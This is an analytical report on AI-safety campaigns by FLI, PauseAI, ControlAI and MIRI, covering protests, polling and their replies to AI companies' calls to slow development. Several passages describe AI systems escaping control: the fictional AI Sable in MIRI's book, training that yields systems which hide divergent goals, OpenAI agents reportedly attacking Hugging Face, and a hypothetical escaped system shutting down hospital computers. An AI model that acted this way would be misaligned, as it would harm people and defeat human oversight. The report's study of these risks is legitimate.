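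These votes don't show that Americans want to stop superintelligence, since people may dislike a data center because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills. The Center for AI Safety warns that a company refused permission in one state can build in another. Some winners support stronger measures. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator for Michigan, favors a pause, but he belongs to his party's progressive wing, and it isn't clear how many colleagues would follow him.

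FLI's broad approach has produced some practical results that have little to do with superintelligence. In March 2026, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. Work like this gives FLI access to conservative politicians who might later listen to its larger demand. It also lets those politicians be tough on AI without restricting frontier companies.

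### PauseAI's volunteers

#### How PauseAI organizes

PauseAI tries to turn people who are worried about AI into campaigners. It encourages them to form local groups, hold protests in their own cities and approach politicians. In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI says that "every volunteer can become an amateur lobbyist". Volunteers write to politicians, ask for meetings and stay in touch afterward. They ask politicians to put AI risk on the agenda and begin work on a treaty. PauseAI thinks the main obstacle is ignorance, and that many politicians who have heard the arguments haven't absorbed them emotionally.

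PauseAI advises its volunteers to refer to what experts think, use simple language and show their feelings. It also tells them not to claim to know that AI will take over or when AGI will arrive, because a significant chance of disaster soon is enough reason to act. The title of MIRI's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses much more certainty.

One protester in London in November 2026 followed this advice closely. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes Chris, 33, who admitted that his fears sounded like science fiction but pointed to the experts who shared them, and said superintelligence could "potentially" come within one or two years. He wanted an immediate moratorium on training larger systems until people could do it safely, which is PauseAI's demand almost word for word.

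#### The protests

PauseAI says protests help it recruit members and bring them closer together, and that even small ones can get good media coverage because the subject is fairly new. In May 2024, it organized protests before an AI summit in Seoul. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, counted thirteen countries where they took place, including Brazil, Germany and Australia. Only about 20 people turned up in London, but the protests made international news.

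Its London protests have grown since then:

| Date | Place | Organizer | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The government's technology department | PauseAI | About 20 |
| Summer 2025 | Google DeepMind | PauseAI | A few dozen |
| February 2026 | From OpenAI's office to those of Meta and Google | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 at its peak |
| 21 November 2026 | From near the BBC to Downing Street | PauseAI UK | "Hundreds" |

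At the 2025 protest, PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise to publish safety information about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on time. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter from PauseAI making the same accusation. The campaign combined a small protest with volunteer lobbying, and politicians could support it more easily than a worldwide pause because it asked one company to do what it had already promised.

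PauseAI held the February 2026 march with Pull the Plug, a group that a former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion had set up a few months earlier. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about AI. It counted 500 people over the whole day, which included an assembly after the march. Transformer found that some marchers feared extinction, while others thought that AI was frivolous or damaged people's ability to think. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the crowd that they didn't agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

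Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, predicted that the February march would look tiny compared with what came next. November's march wasn't obviously bigger, despite the summer's hacking incidents and months of alarming news. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) gives no figure beyond "hundreds". PauseAI UK apparently organized this march without Pull the Plug, so it may have gained supporters of its own. But other causes have drawn far larger crowds in London, as Transformer notes.

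#### Staying within the law

PauseAI's leaders decided early on to keep its protests legal. In 2024, some members discussed on the group's Discord server whether sit-ins would be too disruptive, and one thought they probably wouldn't be. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) reports that the leaders were not considering sit-ins or encampments for the time being. One leader wanted PauseAI to be the "moderate base" for other organizations and said it would never condone violence. Another doubted they were the right person to lead a movement that broke the law.

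StopAI, a separate group in the San Francisco Bay Area, takes the opposite view of lawbreaking. It uses nonviolent civil disobedience to demand a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. The arrests helped the group because a trial would let it argue that the danger justified breaking the law. In November 2025, an investigator for the protesters' public defender walked onto a stage in San Francisco to hand Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a subpoena, which drew more attention than most legal marches do.

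Civil disobedience also carries risks for the movement. Later that month, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside because of an alleged threat from a man who had been part of StopAI. The group said he had renounced nonviolence, and it cut ties with him. Anyone who confuses PauseAI with StopAI might blame PauseAI for such an incident. But politicians might find PauseAI easier to talk to if they see it as the reasonable alternative.

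A third group with a similar name, Stop the AI Race, organized a San Francisco march in July 2026. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* reports that the group's leader, Michael Trazzi, wants an international agreement to stop training more powerful frontier models. Under his proposal, researchers would move to narrow AI and safety work, and people could keep using existing systems. This is close to PauseAI's proposal, but the march was not a PauseAI event.

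### MIRI's turn to the public

#### Why a research institute changed course

By the start of 2024, MIRI had concluded that research on making superintelligence safe was very unlikely to succeed in time. It announced that it would prioritize policy and communications over research, and it closed the team that worked on the mathematical foundations of intelligent agents.

This was a drastic change for an organization whose founder had spent two decades trying to solve the problem. It follows from MIRI's estimate of the danger, since a partial solution would be useless if it came too late to prevent human extinction. A researcher more optimistic about safety work could reasonably see the change as a waste of rare expertise.

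#### The book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it for readers with no technical background, using parables and a long fictional story about an AI named Sable that escapes its makers' control. Despite the title, they don't say that safe superintelligence will always be impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their argument on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, but people ended up wanting other things, such as sweet food and sex, and then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. They expect AI training to go wrong in the same way, producing a system that behaves well while it learns but later finds ways to meet its own goals that don't serve the goals it was trained for.

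The book reached the New York Times bestseller list and won praise from people outside AI, including former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Some reviewers found it clear and alarming, while others thought it relied on analogies where it needed evidence. The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, objected that AI developers have much more control than evolution did, since they can test a model in a wide range of situations and change its training when it misbehaves. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the results of such tests may not hold for a system able to escape. Both sides have a point, and this is probably the most important disagreement about the book.

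A place on the bestseller list is impressive for a book about AI alignment, but it partly reflects good organization. Soares had asked supporters to preorder the book because preorders count toward the first week's sales. Many of those buyers already agreed with him, so the sales figures don't show whether the book persuaded strangers, which is the better test.

#### Speaking to officials

MIRI also addresses policymakers directly. In December 2023, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, spoke at one of the closed-door forums on AI that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held for senators. MIRI's Technical Governance Team publishes papers, including the draft treaty, for officials who want more detail than a popular book can give.

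MIRI also speaks to local audiences. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI appeared on TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, to explain why MIRI fears superintelligence. TVW also presented two objections. Some skeptics say talk of doomsday distracts from harm AI is already doing and could lead to rules that favor the largest companies. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers centralized control of AI the biggest danger because AI will increasingly determine what information people see.

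LeCun's objection applies directly to MIRI's treaty, and MIRI answers that extinction would be worse than centralized control. FLI's ads avoid that argument because they never mention extinction. MIRI has less room to compromise, since an official who doesn't believe in the extinction risk has no reason to accept such a drastic treaty.

### Do the polls support them?

#### FLI's 64%

The 64% support in the poll that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) statement has become the campaign's most useful number. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. A random sample of that size would normally be within about two percentage points of the true figure, so the sample was large enough.

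The meaning of the 64% is less certain. The Center for AI Safety describes these people as believing that superintelligence shouldn't be created, "at least until it is proven safe and controllable". That description covers both people who would welcome superintelligence after enough testing and people who never want it. Both groups support a ban today but would disagree about FLI's exit condition. "Proven safe" is also easy to agree with, since few people will tell a pollster they want an unproven superintelligence. Only 5% backed the status quo, which leaves 31% who gave some other answer.

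Some results from the same survey suit the campaign less well. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. A company that wanted licenses and safety tests could cite that majority against a ban. Most people also expected someone to build superhuman AI eventually, whether or not they wanted it. PauseAI tells its volunteers to inspire hope because people who think AGI is inevitable won't campaign against it.

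#### FLI's second poll

In February 2026, FLI surveyed 1,004 likely voters about the principles in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI, had 83% support, and 77% wanted to stop companies from exploiting children through emotional attachment to AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) explains that people chose between pairs of opposing statements. This method can exaggerate support, because people with mild or mixed feelings still have to pick a side, and the result depends on how attractive the opposing statement sounds. In its summary, FLI says voters reject "fast-and-loose development", but nobody who favors rapid development would describe it that way.

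Aguirre went further at the New Orleans meeting, saying 95% of both Democrats and Republicans want AI to be regulated. That figure may count everyone who wants any rule at all, such as a ban on AI-generated child abuse images. It is well above the figures in FLI's own polls and doesn't measure opinion on superintelligence.

#### What other pollsters found

Pollsters with no part in FLI's campaign have found similar attitudes to regulation. In April 2023, soon after FLI's letter about a six-month pause, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults. About half supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research, slightly fewer than in an earlier YouGov poll. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference. Seventy percent wanted a regulator for AI similar to the one for food and medicines, while 21% did not. In FLI's survey two years later,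 about three-quarters preferred oversight like that for pharmaceuticals.

But in 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of people worried little or not at all about AI's effects in their daily lives. Someone can support a policy when a pollster asks about it and never think about it again, which is one reason politicians often ignore polls like these.

Public concern about AI seems to have grown. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites recent figures showing that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, would keep safety rules even if the rules slowed development. The question about safety rules is more useful than FLI's because it mentions a drawback. In a CBS News poll in May 2026, 67% doubted that the federal government would make sure people use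 AI appropriately.

These polls fit PauseAI's claim that most people already want AI to slow down. Only 2% think AI is too slow and 5% like the status quo, so politicians would probably face little public anger for acting. But the polls give much less support to the particular restrictions, because no respondent had to choose between MIRI's treaty and keeping an American lead over China, or say whether a university should need permission to train a model.

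#### What AI researchers believe

The groups also cite surveys of experts. Scher told TVW that the median AI researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", and FLI claims on its AI page that more than half of experts see a one in ten chance of extinction.

Both claims depend on how the question was worded. The 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, run by the research group AI Impacts, asked about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment in several ways. The median answer was 5% when the question was about AI in general, and reached 10% only when the question specifically mentioned humans losing control of AI. It would be more accurate to say the typical researcher's estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Even 5% is a shocking figure from the people who build the technology, so the campaigners don't need to choose the higher one.

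### Have the campaigns changed minds or policy?

The poll that found 64% support ended more than two weeks before FLI released its October 2025 statement, so the statement can't have produced that support. It may have made an existing opinion more visible, which could matter to politicians who privately worry about AI but think saying so would make them look foolish.

Opinion has probably shifted since, but the summer's hacking incidents and the AI executives' calls for a slowdown would have worried many people even without the campaigns. FLI could better measure the effect of its ads by comparing how opinion changed in the five states where they ran with how it changed in similar states where they didn't.

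The economist Andreas Madestam and his colleagues measured the effect of protests in much the same way. They studied the April 2009 rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, and compared places where rain kept people at home with places that stayed dry. Where the weather allowed larger rallies, Republicans won more votes the following year, and the local members of Congress voted more conservatively. Protests can therefore change policy, but a few hundred people in London can't expect the same result, because the Tea Party drew hundreds of thousands of people and had a major party ready to adopt its demands.

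PauseAI UK's march reached Downing Street nine days before Burnham called for an international agreement on AI. He gave the AI Security Institute's warning and a recent cyberattack as his reasons, though the timing was close enough for PauseAI UK's members to hope they had some influence. He proposed neither a pause nor a ban.

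## Where the four cooperate and disagree, and how they answer the companies' offers to slow down

FLI, PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI share some donors and borrow from each other's texts, but they run separate campaigns with different demands. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began calling for slower development themselves. FLI welcomed parts of their plans and asked for much more, while ControlAI's founder dismissed slowing down as useless against the risk of extinction.

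### Shared donors and borrowed texts

FLI's $200,000 grant to PauseAI US is less than 1% of what FLI gave to other charities in 2025. The global PauseAI was running out of money in mid-2026, which suggests that FLI isn't one of its main backers. FLI could easily afford to be one, since the global PauseAI's entire spending since 2023 equals about 2% of one year of FLI's grants.

Two wealthy donors connect FLI with MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, co-founded FLI and has supported MIRI for many years. Vitalik Buterin, whose gift of crypto tokens made FLI rich, also gave MIRI several million dollars' worth of cryptocurrency in 2021. Tallinn led the first large investment round in Anthropic that same year, so he helped finance a company that FLI now says nobody should trust to police itself. His investment doesn't seem to have softened FLI's demands, which would cost Anthropic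 a great deal.

The groups also rely on each other's work. MIRI offers its draft agreement as a way to carry out the prohibition in FLI's statement, and Max Tegmark of FLI called MIRI's book the most important of the decade. Miotti of ControlAI cites FLI's statement as evidence of political momentum. PauseAI leaves most policy drafting to ControlAI and MIRI.

This division of labor saves effort, but it can confuse politicians. A member of Parliament might hear from a PauseAI volunteer that companies must stop training their best models now, then hear from ControlAI that most AI development can continue.

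### What they disagree about

Yudkowsky's refusal to sign FLI's 2023 letter is probably the clearest case of one group's leader publicly criticizing another group's demand. The groups' other disagreements mostly show up when their leaders describe what they want.

#### Whether to ban only superintelligence

Miotti thinks a narrow ban is easier to win. He writes that ControlAI's American draft bill would prohibit superintelligence "while ensuring other AI development for defence and competitiveness continues". A senator could support that and still say they favor AI. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US describes PauseAI's demand as a treaty to pause frontier AI development. Such a pause would immediately stop work that companies expect to profit from. But Elmore writes that the treaty and the pause "could be implemented in numerous ways", which leaves more room to negotiate than PauseAI's exact limits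 on training suggest.

MIRI thinks banning only superintelligence is too weak, because AI that can automate research might produce superintelligence within months. The political evidence doesn't clearly favor either the narrower or the broader demand. ControlAI's narrower demand reached Parliament as a bill, but the government rejected it. In the US, Sanders and Casar put a ban and a pause in the same bill.

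#### Whether the world needs a new regulator

Miotti and Elmore disagree about international enforcement, though neither mentions the other. Miotti wants strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it, using "credible deterrence" and the West's control over chips. He adds, "That does not mean a global regulator." Elmore would prefer a body like the United Nations to oversee the treaty, because it would give more of the world's people a say.

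Elmore also asks how countries that never had AI programs would share in the benefits. She points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries help with civilian nuclear power if they gave up nuclear weapons. A country such as Brazil would have more reason to join a treaty like that than to accept threats from a coalition it didn't belong to. Miotti's coalition would probably be quicker to set up. MIRI's plan is between the two, since it has an international inspectorate but initially gives the votes to two governments.

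#### Whether to work with people at AI companies

FLI collects signatures from researchers at the leading companies, and Miotti opens his essay with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer. Both treat company employees as valuable witnesses. But Elmore distrusts the views of people whose jobs depend on the AI industry, and calls its leaders "irresponsible industry cowboys".

Her suspicion is reasonable when a company's staff declare its systems safe, because they have a financial interest in saying so. It applies less to warnings. Coxon, for example, had little to gain from telling the public that his colleagues feared their own product. Campaigners can therefore use insiders' warnings without accepting the solutions those insiders propose, which is roughly what FLI and ControlAI do.

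#### Whether to ask for less

MIRI states its full demand even though few governments would consider it. FLI asks for less than its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, wants. He would also stop companies from building AGI, which FLI's superintelligence statement doesn't mention. ControlAI first asks politicians to support a mild statement and later asks some of them to support a ban.

A smaller request attracts more supporters and gives campaigners a reason to come back and ask for more, but governments may grant it and consider the matter closed. This became a practical problem in autumn 2026, when the companies made an offer that sounded like what the campaigners had been asking for.

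### The companies' calls for a slower pace

#### The employees' letter

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools it would need to slow down AI development, if that ever became necessary. They weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

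All four campaigns could support this request, because none of their international plans would work without ways to check what companies are doing. Two months later, Mark Brakel of FLI similarly called for investment in hardware verification.

#### Amodei's first essay

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slowing down now. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the internet by hijacking huge numbers of computers.

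He proposes three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law might otherwise prevent it.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to accept evaluators too, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed that development should slow down. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* adds that OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable model for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group.

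Amodei still thinks the pause FLI proposed in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but governments could have used the time to start work on secure chips for verifying an agreement. If they had started in March 2023, some of those chips might be ready now.

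#### The second essay and Anthropic's delay

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, independent tests and letting the authorities block training that poses an unacceptable risk. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January 2027, and will wait longer if its safety and security still aren't good enough. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

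Amodei's most original proposal would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the next generation. Researchers could study the new model in the meantime. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, during which it can use the model for safety and security research.

The waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement. If companies have to wait 90 days before using each new model to help build the next, there can be at most four rounds in a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26. The limit matters most if AI becomes so good at research that each round would otherwise take only days. But it covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements.

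Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, has estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results from his team's model, which he considers highly uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
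| A 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is presumably this small because research continues during the delay, so the training run can use better methods once it starts. Even the longest delay in the table is five months, while ControlAI wants measures that hold for 20 years.

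### How pacing differs from the campaigners' demands

People easily confuse pacing with a pause. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, for example, calls Amodei's proposal a pause, although he says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

| Proposal | Could companies train more powerful general models? | Could anyone build superintelligence? |
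|---|---|---|
| Pacing (Amodei) | Yes, with delays and inspections | Yes, eventually |
| Prohibition (FLI and ControlAI) | Generally yes, but ControlAI would also restrict dangerous skills and automated research | No, though FLI would lift the ban if its two conditions were met |
| Pause (PauseAI) | Not above its limits, unless someone can guarantee safety | Only if people learn to build it safely and control it democratically |
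| Halt (MIRI) | No, and many kinds of research would stop too | Not until researchers have justified confidence in its safety, perhaps after decades |

Pacing and a prohibition can work together, because companies could slow down on the way to superintelligence and still be required to stop before they got there. Pacing conflicts with PauseAI's demand, because it would allow the training runs that PauseAI wants to stop.

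In his second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He worries that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't.

### FLI's replies

FLI responded to politicians and companies together during the UN General Assembly. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Two days later, Amodei and Altman briefed the Security Council and called for international cooperation and common standards for testing. President Trump had already rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

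On 24 September, Aguirre (2026) described calls for pacing as "welcome" in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, but said that the situation required practical solutions. On 28 September, Brakel replied to "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a joint statement by heads of state that may be the 22-country declaration or a follow-up to it. He called the companies' offer of on-site inspectors and the leaders' call for an international institution "excellent first steps", then explained why they weren't enough.

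| Issue | Amodei | FLI |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to build | Mandatory tests; the authorities can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk | Companies need a license, and must guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before development and again before release |
| Recursive self-improvement | A waiting period of 60–90 days at first | A halt, according to Aguirre; immediate limits until research has made it safe, according to Brakel |
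| Liability | Companies pay for harm if they failed to take reasonable care | Liability for companies, criminal liability for executives if their systems cause significant harm, and no liability shield |
| Companies that break the rules | The authorities can stop training or deployment | Governments exclude them from the market |

The two sides are closer on liability than Brakel's warning suggests. He said in September that a deal must not give the companies a liability shield. In November, Amodei also rejected one, writing that a company that obeys AI regulations should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. He also wants individual states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points.

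They still disagree about what should happen when a company has been careful. Suppose an AI system escapes despite reasonable precautions and shuts down a hospital's computers. Under Amodei's rule, the company might owe nothing. Aguirre's demand doesn't mention fault, so the company's executives could face prosecution. A legislator would probably want to limit prosecution to executives who had acted recklessly.

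Aguirre's first demand would have the largest effect. Nobody can guarantee before building a frontier model that it will be controllable, so a government that enforced the demand literally would stop all frontier training. That is much closer to PauseAI's pause than to FLI's own statement on superintelligence, although Aguirre presents the demand as licensing.

#### Limiting recursive self-improvement

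FLI's demand on recursive self-improvement needs more detail. Aguirre wants to halt development of the capability, whereas Brakel wants to limit its use until researchers have made it safe. A company that keeps people in charge of its AI research might satisfy Brakel, but Aguirre might still object if it built a system that could do the research without them.

Amodei explains why a definition matters. AI companies have used their models for years to filter data and make calculations on chips more efficient. At the other extreme, a future model could build its successor without human involvement, and he agrees that no company should allow this. FLI hasn't said where between these extremes the legal limit should be. ControlAI's UK bill gives a more usable answer, because it bans AI systems from directing research unless a person approves each important stage.

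FLI's demand is nevertheless more cautious than Amodei's about when to lift the restriction. His waiting period ends after a fixed number of days unless the authorities extend it, even if researchers have learned nothing reassuring about the new model. Brakel's limit would last until researchers had made the process safe.

### What ControlAI, MIRI and PauseAI say instead

Of the four, ControlAI opposes pacing most strongly. Miotti writes that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". On 23 September, the day Amodei and Altman briefed the Security Council, he published an essay in TIME urging governments not to wait for "another warning shot". He had argued in June, in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, that testing models before release fell far short of what was needed, because there was "no technical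 solution in sight" for controlling a superintelligence.

"Nothing" is too strong, because ControlAI's own plan depends on gaining time, and even a few months would help if people used them well. Miotti's better point is that pacing sets no point at which companies must stop, so a company could follow every rule and still build a system nobody can control.

MIRI challenges Amodei's belief that companies can build AI safely. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. Scher told TVW that superintelligence built with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong". In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, published three days after Amodei's first essay, Soares (2026) called on people to heed the warning signs immediately.

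If MIRI is right, Anthropic has already met its own condition for stopping and doesn't realize it. thezvi notes that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would discover that it could no longer build AI safely. Anthropic could make its promise more convincing by publishing which test results would lead it to stop.

PauseAI wants governments to impose a stop, whatever the companies promise. Its French and British groups marched in November, after Anthropic and OpenAI made their first commitments. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, responded to the London march in Common Dreams by supporting "a temporary, global pause".

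Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, made a similar proposal after Meta's AI chief warned that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI. Fithian noticed that the executive hadn't said Meta would slow down or stop. He wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the US negotiated a deal with China.

### Is pacing a first step or a way to keep going?

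Campaigners who accept pacing as a first step would gain evaluators and government powers that a pause would also need. An evaluator working inside Anthropic could later check that the company was obeying a pause. A government with the authority to block one dangerous training run could use the same procedure to block many. Lifland supports the waiting period partly because trying it now gives companies practice.

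But Lifland wants the United States to do much more. He would have the country pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate a slowdown. MIRI's agreement is one of the two deals he suggests. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

Critics of pacing worry that companies will use it to keep control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead loses less than its rivals when everyone slows down. The Tribune suggests that Amodei may want to pre-empt regulation and asks who would choose the evaluators.

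thezvi reports that the companies have given evaluators less than the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also expects that some companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law but reveal little. Under a voluntary scheme, evaluators could do little about either problem except complain.

A law would solve part of this, and it would also avoid a legal problem with Amodei's second step. If rival companies agree to release fewer products, regulators may treat them as a cartel, but a law that slows them all down doesn't require such an agreement. Altman thinks companies can begin adopting shared standards without waiting for an antitrust exemption, but standards for safety tests are easier to defend in court than an agreement to limit progress.

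FLI's approach seems the most sensible for a campaign that wants a ban, because it accepts the inspectors and rejects the idea that the companies have done enough. Miotti gives politicians a simpler message, but if ControlAI opposed a pacing law, it could lose powers that would help enforce the ban it wants. It would still have good reason to oppose a pacing law that shielded companies from liability or stopped states from passing stricter rules, since either would make a later ban harder to win.

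It is too early to say whether pacing has weakened support for stronger measures. Elizabeth Warren backed a pause four days after Amodei's first essay, and Sanders and Casar introduced their bill the following week. But Andy Burnham, who had spoken to Amodei about the risks, chose a plan based on transparency and independent checks, which is much like the companies' proposals.
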